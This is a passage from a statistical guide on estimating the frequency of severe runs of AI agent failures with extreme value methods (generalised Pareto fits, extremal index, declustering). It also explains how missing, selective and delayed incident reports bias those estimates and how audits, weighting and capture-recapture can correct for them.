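An analyst using *threshold exceedances* instead keeps every run above a high threshold and models how far each one exceeds it. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) derives both methods from the same limit, in which the largest values behave like points of a Poisson process, and the shape ξ is the same in both.

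A threshold usually keeps more of the severe runs in a short log than block maxima do. Suppose 20 runs a year in the invented queue each take more than 10 hours of staff time to repair. A three-year log then has about 60 runs above the 10-hour threshold but only three annual maxima. Annual maxima would also include the worst run of a quiet year, even if it was mild, and leave out the second-worst run of a bad year. Monthly blocks only partly solve these problems. If the 20 runs occur at random, they fall in about 10 different months on average, so the analyst would discard about half of them and use milder runs for the other two months.

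Block maxima are still useful when the operator has recorded only the worst outage each month. They also reduce clustering, because several severe runs in the same week usually contribute only one maximum.

### The generalised Pareto distribution

The standard model for threshold exceedances is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If *u* is the threshold and *X* the severity of a run, then for *x* above *u*

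$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

which becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$ when ξ is zero. The justification resembles the one for using a normal distribution for averages. For a wide class of continuous distributions, the excess over a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises.

The *scale* σ sets the typical size of the excess, in the same units as the severity. The *shape* ξ determines how heavy the tail is:

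- If ξ is zero, each additional hour of severity reduces the number of runs by the same proportion.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very severe runs are much more common than the moderately severe ones would suggest. The variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and so is the mean if ξ is 1 or more.
- If ξ is negative, no run can exceed *u* − σ/ξ. With a threshold of 10 hours, a scale of 6 and a shape of −0.2, the limit would be 40 hours.

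There may be a real limit on run length if a supervisor always stops the agent after a certain number of failures, but a negative shape estimate from a short log is not good evidence of one.

To get a recurrence rate, multiply the probability above by λ, the number of runs a year that exceed the threshold. Continuing the invented example, let λ be 20, the threshold 10 hours and the scale 6 hours, and suppose for now that severe runs occur independently of each other. How often does a run of more than 50 hours occur? If the shape is zero, the rate is

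$$20 \times e^{-40/6} \approx 0.025 \text{ a year},$$

or about once in 39 years. If the shape is 0.3, the rate is

$$20 \times (1 + 0.3 \times 40/6)^{-1/0.3} = 20 \times 3^{-3.33} \approx 0.51 \text{ a year},$$

or once in 1.9 years. If it is 0.5, such runs occur about once a year.

### How little data separates the shapes

Here is the number of runs an operator should expect in one year for each shape:

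| Repair time | Shape 0 | Shape 0.3 | Shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 hours | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Over 20 hours | 3.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Over 30 hours | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Over 50 hours | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The counts above 15 hours are nearly the same, and the differences above 20 hours are small compared with chance variation. Even a year with two runs over 30 hours would be consistent with any of the three shapes. In practice the analyst must also estimate the scale, which makes the shapes harder to tell apart because a larger scale can partly offset a smaller shape.

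For maximum-likelihood estimates with ξ above −0.5, the standard error of the estimated shape in large samples is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of runs above the threshold. With 20 runs, it is between 0.22 and 0.34 for the shapes in the table. A 5% test would need about 100 runs, or five years of data, for an 80% chance of distinguishing a shape of 0.3 from zero. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.3 would take about 360 runs, or 18 years. Few agents will run unchanged for that long, so a report should give return periods for every plausible shape, even if they range from one year to 39.

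With so few runs, the choice of software can affect the estimates. Belzile and colleagues tested several packages on 1,000 simulated samples with an average of 20 exceedances each. Some packages estimated a shape of exactly zero suspiciously often, and many allowed shapes below −1, where the method breaks down. Another package failed more often when the shape was negative, so its successful estimates were too high on average. An analyst with 20 runs should fit the model with at least two packages and find out why if the results differ.

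### Choosing a threshold

If the threshold is too low, the analyst fits the model to ordinary runs, which may not resemble the worst ones. If it is too high, too few runs are left to fit the model. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 hours would leave only four to six runs a year.

Two plots help with this choice. They rely on a property of the generalised Pareto distribution, which Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, summarise. If the model is right above a threshold *u*, it is also right above any higher threshold *u′*, with the same shape and a new scale of

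$$\sigma' = \sigma + \xi\,(u'-u).$$

A *parameter stability plot* shows the estimated shape at a series of thresholds. It should be level, within error, once the threshold is high enough. A *mean excess plot* shows the average amount by which runs exceed each threshold. This average is σ′/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, so the plot should become a straight line. In the example, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 hours would leave the mean excess at 6 hours if the shape is zero. The mean excess would rise from 8.6 to 12.9 hours if the shape is 0.3, and from 12 to 22 hours if it is 0.5.

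Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold above which both plots look stable. This takes a lot of judgement, because both plots become erratic at high thresholds, where few runs remain. A level stretch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points come from mostly the same runs.

### The extremal index

So far in the example, we have treated severe runs as independent. In practice, a bad release may cause one severe run on Monday and another on Tuesday after a failed repair, and for most purposes these two runs are one episode.

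The *extremal index*, θ, measures this clustering. Let τ be the expected number of runs above a high level in some period. If severe runs were independent, the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-\tau}$. With clustering it is

$$P(\text{none}) \approx e^{-\theta\tau},$$

where θ is between 0 and 1. (Strictly, θ is the value for which this holds in the limit, as the period gets longer and the level rises to keep τ fixed.) Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, show why θ usually equals the reciprocal of the average cluster size. As a simple case, if every value in an independent series appears twice in a row, clusters have two members and θ is 1/2.

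Clustering doesn't change the expected number of severe runs, but it lowers the chance of seeing any in a given year. In the example with a shape of 0.3, the queue averages 0.51 runs a year above 50 hours. If these runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 40%. If they come in clusters of 2.5 on average, θ is 0.4 and there are 0.21 clusters a year, or one every 4.9 years, so the chance falls to 19%. A year without a severe run is therefore weaker evidence of safety when severe runs cluster.

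The *return level* is the severity that episodes exceed once in *T* years on average. Setting the expected number of episodes in *T* years equal to one gives

$$x_T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\theta\lambda T)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

or $u + \sigma\ln(\theta\lambda T)$ when ξ is zero. With independent runs, the ten-year level in the example is 42 hours for a shape of zero, 88 for 0.3 and 168 for 0.5. With a shape of 0.3 and θ of 0.4, it is 64 hours.

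An analyst can also keep only the worst run of each cluster, fit the model to those runs and let λ be the number of clusters a year. The formula then omits θ, because including it would count the clustering twice. Either way, the return level describes the worst run in a cluster, not the total harm from all its runs.

Autocorrelation is a poor guide to θ. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, θ is 1 for any φ between −1 and 1, so the most extreme values don't cluster in the limit. If the noise has a heavy-tailed Student *t* distribution with α degrees of freedom, θ for the size of the values is $1-|\varphi|^{\alpha}$, which is 0.3 when φ is 0.7 and α is 1. An analyst therefore has to estimate θ from the severe runs themselves, and an estimate at 10 hours may not apply at 50.

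### The limit on long-range dependence

The theory allows strong dependence between severe runs that are close together, but requires severe runs far apart to be nearly independent. Cai (2019), in *A nonparametric estimator of the extremal index*, gives the standard condition, usually called *D(uₙ)*. Take two parts of a log of *n* observations with at least *l* observations between them. Let *A* be the event that there is no exceedance at a chosen set of times in the earlier part, and *B* the same for the later part. The condition requires

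$$|P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)| \le \alpha_{n,l},$$

where α must shrink to zero as the log grows, for some separation *l* that becomes long but is a vanishing fraction of the log. The sequence must also be stationary.

An agent that never clears its memory could break this condition, because a wrong note saved in January might still be causing severe runs in December. Severe runs at opposite ends of the log would then be dependent no matter how long the log is, and the analyst could not treat any of the clusters as independent.

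### Estimating the extremal index

Suppose that a 210-day log from the queue has a run of more than 10 hours on days 3, 4, 5, 40, 41, 90, 91, 92, 93, 150, 200 and 201. These 12 days correspond to about 21 a year, close to the rate in the example. The common estimators give very different values of θ:

| Estimator | Setting | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5-day gap | 5/12, or 0.42 |
| Runs | 40-day gap | 4/12, or 0.33 |
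| Blocks | 30-day blocks | 6/12, or 0.50 |
| Intervals | None apart from the threshold | 0.72 |
| K-gaps | *K* = 1 day | 0.37 |

The *runs estimator* divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. Its name refers to runs of quiet days, not runs of failures. Two exceedances belong to the same cluster if the gap between them is shorter than a chosen limit. A limit of five days gives five clusters. A limit of 40 days gives four, because it joins days 3 to 5 with days 40 and 41. A limit of 60 days joins all the exceedances into one cluster.

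The *blocks estimator* divides the log into equal blocks and counts each block with at least one exceedance as one cluster. With 30-day blocks, a boundary falls between days 90 and 91 and splits one cluster in two, so the estimate rises to 6/12. Longer blocks would split fewer clusters but combine more separate ones. *Sliding blocks* start on every possible day, so the estimate doesn't depend on one arbitrary set of boundaries.

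Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, note that the method of identifying clusters often has a large effect on the results. Their *intervals estimator* avoids the problem by using the gaps between exceedances directly. As *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) explains, gaps within a cluster become negligible at high thresholds compared with gaps between clusters. In units of the average gap, a gap is therefore zero with probability 1 − θ, and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The average gap is then 1 and the average squared gap is 2/θ, so the analyst can estimate θ from how much the gaps vary. With *N* exceedances and gaps $T_i$, the version for whole days in *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) is

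$$\hat\theta = \frac{2\left(\sum (T_i-1)\right)^2}{(N-1)\sum (T_i-1)(T_i-2)} .$$

The 12 days have 11 gaps. Seven of them are one day long and contribute nothing to either sum. The other four, of 35, 49, 57 and 50 days, give

$$\hat\theta = \frac{2 \times 187^2}{11 \times 8810} \approx 0.72 .$$

This implies clusters of only 1.4 exceedances on average, which is hard to reconcile with the list. The average is this low because the four long gaps vary far less than exponential gaps would, and the formula gives a higher value, meaning weaker clustering, when the gaps vary less. If the four long gaps were exactly equal and the short ones negligible, the formula would give 2 × 4/11, or 0.73. It would give about half that, close to the runs estimate, if the long gaps varied as much as exponential gaps typically do.

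Four random exponential gaps would be this similar less than 1% of the time, which is reason to suspect that something regular, such as a release every seven weeks, causes the clusters. If so, 0.72 is not a useful estimate, because it assumes that the clusters are randomly timed. The sensible count of episodes in this log is five, since any gap limit from 2 to 35 days gives the same five clusters.

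The *K-gaps estimator* from Süveges and Davison subtracts *K* days from each gap and sets any negative result to zero. It treats gaps that become zero as within clusters and the rest as exponential gaps between clusters. If $N_C$ gaps remain above zero, $S_i$ are the shortened gaps and *q* is the share of days with an exceedance, the estimate is the value of θ that maximises

$$(N-1-N_C)\log(1-\theta) + 2N_C\log\theta - \theta\,q\sum S_i .$$

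For the 12 days, with *K* equal to 1, the log-likelihood is 7 log(1 − θ) + 8 log θ − 10.7θ, which is greatest at θ = 0.37. The similar lengths of the long gaps have little effect because the formula uses only the number of long gaps and their total length.

In simulations by Süveges and Davison, the K-gaps estimator was generally more accurate than the intervals estimator when *K* was suitable. When *K* was too small, it substantially overestimated θ in one example. The intervals estimator can also be very inaccurate when there are few exceedances. In *A new blocks estimator for the extremal index*, Ferreira and Ferreira (2021) tested the intervals estimator on samples of 1,000 values from a Markov chain whose true θ was 0.33. The typical error was 0.09 with about 100 exceedances (the highest 10% of values), but 0.32, nearly as large as θ, with about 10 (the highest 1%).

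### Statistical declustering

There are several ways to choose the gap limit from the data. Cai's method lengthens the limit until the estimate of θ stops falling by more than $1/\sqrt{k}$ at each step, where *k* is the number of exceedances. For the 12 days, that is 0.29. The estimate falls from 1 to 5/12 when the limit first joins consecutive days, and no later step is as large as 0.29, so the method chooses five clusters. (Cai proved that the method works for large samples, so this agreement is only mildly reassuring with 12 exceedances.)

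Ferro and Segers use their estimate of θ to decluster automatically. *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) describes how the analyst multiplies the number of gaps by θ, rounds down and treats that many of the longest gaps as breaks between clusters. For the 12 days this gives seven breaks, but only four gaps are longer than a day. The other three breaks would have to be chosen arbitrarily from seven one-day gaps. The sensible solution is to reduce the number of breaks until there is no tie, which again leaves five clusters.

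Süveges and Davison offer a test of *K* and the threshold together. If the model of gaps is right, two ways of calculating how much information the gaps carry about θ should agree, and a large difference indicates a problem. They applied the test to daily minimum temperatures in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, from 1901 to 2006. It showed the clearest signs of a problem at the 98th percentile, the threshold that the usual plots had suggested, and supported the 99th percentile with a *K* of 4. The test works well with at least 80 exceedances, which would take four years to collect in the example. With fewer, it may miss serious problems.

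Declustering can also fail to make the remaining extremes independent. In *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024) studied daily losses in the S&P 500 from 1961 to 2022. They estimated θ at 0.20, which implies about five extreme losses per cluster. When they kept only the largest losses that were more than 20 trading days apart, θ rose to 0.44, still far below 1. The same procedure often works for climate data. Large losses cluster partly because markets stay volatile for long periods, and an agent with long hard periods could have the same problem. An analyst should therefore estimate θ again after declustering rather than assume that the remaining runs are independent.

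### Whole-number run lengths

The generalised Pareto distribution is continuous, but run lengths are whole numbers and often tie. In the Markov chain with a 30% repeat probability, 70% of the runs that exceed any whole-number threshold exceed it by exactly one failure.

Treating these lengths as continuous can cause large errors. Among runs longer than a threshold in that chain, the share that exceed it by more than 10 failures is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. The average excess is 1.43 failures. A fitted continuous model with a shape of zero has that average as its scale and gives a share of $e^{-7}$, or about 900 in a million, which is 150 times too high. Subtracting half a failure from each excess reduces the error to a factor of about 3.6.

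A *discrete generalised Pareto distribution* avoids this error. It assigns each whole number the probability that the continuous distribution gives to the interval from that number to the next. Among runs of at least *m* failures, the share with at least *m* + *j* is then

$$\left(1+\xi\,\frac{j}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

When ξ is zero, this is $e^{-j/\sigma}$, so the number of runs falls by the same factor with each additional failure in run length. The Markov chain fits this form exactly, with a scale σ of 1/ln(1/0.3), or about 0.83 failures.

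Rounding matters much less for long outages. If the scale is 100 failures, the continuous model is only about 5% off for runs that exceed the threshold by more than 1,000. Threshold plots still need care with whole-number data, because raising the threshold from 10 to 10.9 keeps the same runs above it but reduces each excess by 0.9.

*Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (Robert, 2009) states that the standard theory requires the chance of exceeding a high level to be almost the same as the chance of reaching it. For the Markov chain, the chance of exceeding a given length is always 30% of the chance of reaching it, so the condition fails however high the threshold. It also fails for independent failures, which is why the longest run has no smooth limit. The discrete model is still useful for describing run lengths in these cases, but the general theorem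 doesn't justify using it to extrapolate.

Modeling a run's total severity makes more sense than modeling its length when harm varies a lot between failures and the operator can measure it in hours or money. Severity totals usually have fewer ties, and the result is closer to what the operator cares about. However, costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars can tie as badly as run lengths. Length is the better choice when each failure does about the same harm or the severity figures are unreliable.

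A run's total severity also doesn't show whether the harm came from one failure or several. In the earlier log of 40 tasks, the run with the greatest harm was a single failure that took nine minutes to fix. If the worst totals mostly come from individual failures like that, the estimated tail describes how bad one failure can be and gives little information about long runs.

### When not to use the method

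An unstable threshold plot is a good reason not to go on with an extreme-value estimate. Süveges and Davison describe daily rainfall at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, where statisticians had fitted a Gumbel distribution to the annual maxima with no sign of a bad fit. In December 1999, three consecutive days brought 120, 410 and 290 millimetres of rain. The worst day had almost three times as much rain as any day in the previous 40 years, and the resulting disaster killed about 30,000 people.

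Süveges and Davison used only the earlier data to estimate how often a day with 410 millimetres of rain should occur. The estimated shape parameter was 0.27 and the return period about 600 years with a threshold at the 97th percentile, compared with −0.03 and 30 million years at the 99th. The standard error of the shape was 0.14 in both cases, and neither fit looked poor. Adding December 1999 to the data reduced the return periods to 65 and 300 years. The threshold plots were unstable even before that addition, so an analyst who took them seriously would not have reported any of these figures with confidence.

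The likely explanation is a mixture of causes, such as different kinds of storm. The same could easily happen with an agent. Suppose that errors in memory cause an average of 19 runs a year above 10 hours in the queue, and a supplier's outages cause one. Both kinds have a shape of zero, but the scale is 5 hours for errors in memory and 40 hours for outages. Runs above 50 hours then occur about once in 2.7 years, nearly always because of an outage. An analyst who pooled all the runs and assumed a shape of zero would get a scale of 6.75 hours and a return period of 19 years for runs above 50 hours. A one-year log has a 37% chance of containing no outage, and the estimate would then be about 157 years.

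Fitting each cause separately removes this error, but only if the log has enough runs from the rare cause. With one outage a year, a ten-year log would have only about ten outages, too few to estimate the shape of their distribution.

A handful of clusters gives an imprecise estimate even if they contain many runs, because precision depends mainly on the number of independent episodes. The 12 severe days in the example form only five clusters. If the analyst keeps the worst run from each, the formula for the standard error of the shape gives 0.45 or more when the shape is zero or above, and the formula is unreliable with so few values. Five values are too few to distinguish a tail in which a 50-hour run occurs once in decades from one in which it occurs every year.

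## How missing and selective reports distort runs

The estimates so far have treated the log as complete. Real logs miss some failures, and the failures they contain are rarely a random selection. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Even if each filter passed 80% of the failures that reached it, only 26% would pass all six.

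A private log has fewer filters, but even small losses can badly distort estimates of runs. A log that misses 10% of failures understates the failure rate by 10%, but it can understate the rate of long runs by far more, or overstate it.

### Missed failures break up long runs

Suppose the reviewers of the invented queue catch 90% of failures, and the log shows the other 10% as successes. The *recording probability*, *r*, is then 0.9. If each miss is independent of the others, a run of ten failures appears whole in the log with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

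In the version of the queue with a 30% repeat probability, a logged run continues only if the next task fails and the reviewers catch it. With *p* as the failure rate and *a* as the repeat probability,

$$\text{logged rate of runs of at least } k = p\,r\,(ar)^{k-1}(1-ar).$$

For runs of ten, this gives a rate of 0.10 a month instead of the true 0.28, so missing a tenth of the failures hides nearly two-thirds of the long runs.

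This distortion is hard to detect from the log. After any number of failures, 27% of logged runs continue, just as they would in a complete log if the repeat probability were 27%. The only clue comes after a logged failure followed by one apparent success. The next task is then a logged failure 2.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% after successes in general, because some of those apparent successes were really failures. But an agent that recovers briefly and then repeats its mistake would produce the same pattern.

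Missed failures can also make runs look more common. Take the version of the queue in which all 20,000 monthly failures come in 20 outages of 1,000 tasks each. With 90% of failures logged, a strict run rule gives these monthly counts:

| Length of run | True number | Number in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 20 | 697 |
| 50 or more | 20 | 9.9 |
| 100 or more | 20 | 0.05 |

The missed failures break each outage into dozens of pieces. An analyst would report far too many runs of ten and would see a run of 100 only about once in 21 months, even though 20 outages of 1,000 failures each happen every month. The recorded number of runs can therefore exceed the true number, unlike the recorded number of failures.

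A gap-tolerant rule, under which up to five successes in a row don't end a run, solves most of this problem. An outage is then split only if the reviewers miss six failures in a row, which would happen in about one outage in 1,000. Each outage appears as a run of about 900 failures, and dividing that count by 0.9 gives roughly the right length.

The distortion also depends on which failures are missing. The log can lose entire runs if the logging service goes down together with the agent, or if a reviewer doesn't know a refund rule. If 10% of runs disappear entirely and the rest are intact, the logged rate of runs of ten falls only from 0.28 to 0.25 a month. If individual missed failures leave no row and the tasks aren't numbered, the log shows a shorter run rather than a broken one, and the logged rate is 0.13 a month. The log contains 90% of failures whether the missing ones remove, shorten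 or break runs, so an analyst needs to know how failures go missing as well as how many do.

Mathematicians have studied a related problem for extreme values. *The asymptotic distribution of maxima of stationary random sequences under random replacing* (2023) credits Mladenović and Piterbarg (2006) with first working out how randomly missing observations affect the maximum of a stationary sequence. Their result assumes that extremes don't cluster, so it doesn't cover severe runs that come in groups. Hall and Hüsler (2006) studied how randomly replacing observations affects the extremal index, which measures clustering, but they assumed that the replacement is independent of the values. Incident logs often violate this assumption because people are more likely to record a severe run than a mild one.

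Even random losses of records change the extremal index. The earlier 210-day log had 12 severe days in five clusters, an index of 0.42. If each severe day had a 50% chance of going unrecorded, the log would contain six severe days on average, in 3.8 clusters, and the index would be about 0.64, making severe days look less clustered than they are. The number of clusters would fall by only 24%, because a cluster remains in the log if any of its severe days is recorded.

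Filling the gaps can cause the opposite error. Ferreira, Martins and Temido (2019), in *Extremal behaviour of a periodically controlled sequence with imputed values*, analyse a rule that replaces a missing value with the largest earlier value, looking back only as far as the last one that was certain to be recorded. Under this rule, a missing day after a severe day also counts as severe. This creates clusters, so an analyst who fills gaps this way has to correct the extremal index for them.

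### Long runs attract notice

Some records begin only when somebody notices a problem. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the run it belongs to, for example because a customer complains, and an engineer then finds the whole run in the log. A run of *L* failures gets noticed with probability

$$1 - 0.95^L .$$

The chance of being noticed is 5% for a single failure, 40% for a run of ten and 92% for a run of 50. A run of ten is eight times as likely to be noticed as a single failure.

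The queue with a 30% repeat probability has 14,000 runs a month, counting single failures, and 2.7% of them (378) contain at least four failures. The operator would notice about 980 runs, of which 7.8% (77) are that long. Long runs are therefore nearly three times as common among noticed runs as among all runs, even though the operator misses most of them. If the operator applied the 7.8% share to all 14,000 runs, the estimate would be about 1,100 long runs a month, nearly three times the actual number.

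This bias fades as runs get longer. If each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed, 99% of runs of 90 failures get noticed, so an analyst using extreme-value methods can largely avoid the bias by setting the threshold at 90 failures. Raising the threshold doesn't help with failures that customers can't see. An agent that gives refunds that are slightly too large could do so thousands of times without a complaint.

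### Merged reports, entry rules and news attention

Another problem with public records is that somebody has to decide which reports describe the same event. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English and Chinese, and found 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. It then used a model to predict whether pairs of similar reports described the same event.

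Zhang and colleagues first joined reports in chains, so that if report A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This merged more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection, into a single incident. Chaining can therefore hide a long series of separate failures inside one entry. They then required every report in an incident to match every other, and got 54,386 incidents. This stricter rule can make one failure look like several. On test data with 351 real incidents, it produced 476.

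Of the 54,386 incidents, 29.8% had only one report, while the most heavily covered had 151. Incidents with one report were nearly missed, so newspapers probably missed many others entirely. We can't work out how many from the 29.8%, partly because an entry can also have only one report when a real incident is split into several entries.

Uneven coverage can create false clusters by itself. The average incident in RiskNet has 4.87 reports, with a standard deviation of 8.99. Suppose such incidents occurred independently, as a Poisson process, and all the reports of each one appeared in the same month. The monthly number of reports would then have a variance about 21 times its mean. Abraham and colleagues found ratios of 12 to 14 in their report-based counts, and ratios of that size could arise without any clustering of the incidents themselves.

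The OECD's monitor can count one incident as several. Its software processes news in a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that related articles published more than four days apart may become separate incidents. An accident reported on the 1st, discussed on the 8th and taken to court on the 20th could be recorded as three accidents in one month.

Entry rules can also exclude a slow run altogether. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up gradually are therefore unlikely to appear. If a system makes a thousand small errors over six months, an editor may find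 no single event to record as an incident.

When entry rules change, the apparent rate of runs can change a lot. Suppose the queue's reviewers get better training, and the probability that they record a failure rises from 60% to 90%, while the agent stays the same. Logged failures rise by half, from 12,000 to 18,000 a month, but logged runs of at least four failures rise from 57 to 259. An analyst who didn't know about the training would probably conclude that something had gone badly wrong with the agent.

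News attention also changes the probability that an incident is recorded, but the analyst can't look up the date of the change. Suppose 100 unrelated minor incidents happen every month, and journalists normally report one. After a prominent accident, they look for similar stories and report five. The record then looks as if one event set off several others, the pattern a Hawkes process describes, although no failure caused another.

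Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for attention in their study of deepfakes, using the number of Google searches for the word. In their model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. But a real surge in deepfakes would also make people search for the word, so removing the effect of searches could remove part of the surge.

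### Auditing the log

The best way to correct for missed failures is to measure the recording probability directly. The operator draws a random sample of tasks, grades each carefully and checks how many of the failures were already in the log. If the operator grades 5,000 tasks and finds 100 failures, 90 of which are in the log, the estimated recording probability is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points.

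The analyst can correct for missing reports in the Markov queue by dividing the logged failure rate and repeat probability by 0.9, the share of failures that are logged. The failure rate rises from 1.8% to its true value of 2%, and the repeat probability rises from 27% to its true value of 30%. The corrected rate of runs of ten is 0.28 a month.

The correction magnifies any error in the audit. The corrected rate is 0.15 a month if the recording probability is 96%, and 0.53 a month if it is 84%. These probabilities are two standard errors above and below the audit's estimate. Quadrupling the audit to 20,000 tasks would halve the standard error.

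The auditors' own mistakes matter even more because successes greatly outnumber failures. If they wrongly marked 0.2% of successful tasks as failures, they would add 1,960 false failures in a month to the 2,000 that the reviewers had missed. The recording probability would appear to be 82%, and the corrected rate of runs of ten would be 0.67 a month, more than twice the true rate. A second auditor should therefore check every failure the first one finds that isn't in the log.

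The correction also assumes that reviewers are as likely to miss a failure in a long run as one that occurs alone. A random sample of single tasks can't test this, so the operator should also grade some unbroken stretches of the log, including some with several logged failures close together. The correction is reasonable if the missed failures in these stretches are scattered, but if they come in groups, the analyst has to estimate how often whole runs are missing from the log.

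### Weighting by the chance of notice

For records that depend on notice, the usual correction is to count each noticed run as several. With a 5% chance per failure, a noticed single failure stands for 20 such failures and counts as 20. A noticed run of ten counts as 2.5, and a run of 50 as 1.08. In general, the weight is one divided by the chance of notice:

$$\text{weight of a run of length } L = \frac{1}{1-0.95^L} .$$

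If the 5% figure is right, the weighted counts are correct on average. The operator can check the figure by searching a sample of the full log for runs and counting how many of each length had already led to a complaint. Without this check, the weights are guesswork. The method also can't recover a type of run that has no chance of being noticed, because the record contains none to weight.

The formula fails if noticing a run also ends it. Suppose a fault continues until a customer complains, and each failure has a 5% chance of prompting a complaint. Every run is then noticed, so weighting would only introduce an error. The average run has 20 failures, and about 8% of runs have more than 50. Those lengths mostly reflect how quickly customers complain. If each failure were half as likely to prompt a complaint, the average run would double to 40 failures without any change in the fault.

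### Comparing two lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many events are missing from two incomplete lists by counting how many appear in both. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it for cases of disease. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, a second has 200, and 100 are in both. The first list contains half of the second, so its recording probability is about half, and the total is about 600. In symbols,

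$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the number of incidents in both.

This method works if both lists draw from the same set of incidents, the analyst matches them correctly, and being in one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being in the other. Matching news reports is difficult. If the analyst recognised only 75 of the 100 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 600 to 800.

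A more serious problem is that capture-recapture assumes the databases find incidents independently, but they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose 3,000 incidents occurred and the press covered only 600. If two databases each picked incidents at random from that coverage, capture-recapture would give an estimate of about 600 and miss the other 2,400.

The self-harm searches by Mengesha and colleagues give an idea of how far off this could be. They found six individual cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor, and they think the two databases draw on largely overlapping sources. The estimated total would be six if all three OECD cases were also in the other database, and 18 if only one was. Mengesha and colleagues themselves estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 4 million American conversations that year. That figure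 is very rough, but no plausible error would bring it near 18.

Company filings might offer a more independent list of incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months and graded the most specific disclosure they found, on a scale from a mention of the incident itself to nothing related.

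A comparison like this can show how many of the database's incidents reach investors, but not how many incidents the database missed. Estimating that by capture-recapture requires the number of incidents that appear only in filings, and the search couldn't find those because it started from the database. Filings are also selective. Companies write them for investors, and a large company has little reason to mention an incident that won't affect its finances.

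An operator can often find better pairs of lists, such as automatic alarms and customer complaints, but these are still unlikely to be independent because both catch long runs more easily than short ones. Suppose there are 100 short runs and 100 long ones, and each list catches 10% of the short runs and 80% of the long ones. Each list then has 90 runs, about 65 are in both, and the estimated total is 125 instead of 200. Estimating short and long runs separately gives 100 of each, but the estimate for short runs depends on an expected overlap of only one run. If alarms catch only error codes while customers complain only about wrong answers, the lists will have little overlap and the estimate will be too high.

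### Correcting for delay

Recent periods look safer than they were if some reports haven't arrived yet. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026, but not all of them describe events from those months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Counting incidents by the date they happened puts older cases in the right period but leaves the latest months incomplete.

The standard correction, called *nowcasting*, divides a recent count by the share of reports that normally arrive that soon after the incidents. If 20% of reports arrive within a month and the latest month has four reports, the corrected count is 20. Abraham and colleagues found that 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the record within four months, and they multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

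Nowcasting assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. For self-driving vehicles, the average delay was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports greatly raises the average. They corrected the latest six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. Under their fitted curve, however, about 18% of delays exceed six months. If the curve is right, months they treated as complete were still missing many incidents. Nowcasting also can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

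Scaling up a count to correct for late reports does not restore the runs that the missing reports break up. If the log so far contains 80% of the queue's failures from last week, dividing the count by 0.8 gives a good estimate of the total, but a run of ten failures has only an 11% chance of appearing whole. With 99% of the failures logged, the chance is 90%. It is usually better to leave the latest weeks out of the study until nearly all the reports have arrived.

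### Bounds

If an operator knows that outcomes are missing but has no audit, second list or record of delays, the analyst can count the severe runs twice, first treating every missing outcome as a success and then as a failure.

If the outcomes of tasks 6 and 26 in the earlier log of 40 tasks were unknown, we could tell only that it contained between one and three severe runs. If both tasks succeeded, the only strict run of at least four failures is tasks 12 to 16. If both failed, tasks 3 to 8 and tasks 24 to 28 are also severe runs.

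These bounds require almost no assumptions, but they widen quickly. If a whole day is missing from the queue's log, the upper bound includes a run of about 33,000 failures. The analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming a defensible limit, such as that no more than half of the missing tasks failed, but should state the limit next to the result. Bounds also work only if the analyst knows which outcomes are missing. When the log wrongly shows failures as successes, any recorded success could be a failure, and the upper bound is useless without some limit on how many failures the reviewers missed.

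Mengesha and colleagues recommend making no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. The same rule is sensible for the rate of severe runs. If the plausible range is from once a month to once in ten years, for example, the log needs an audit.

### A test against mandatory collision reports

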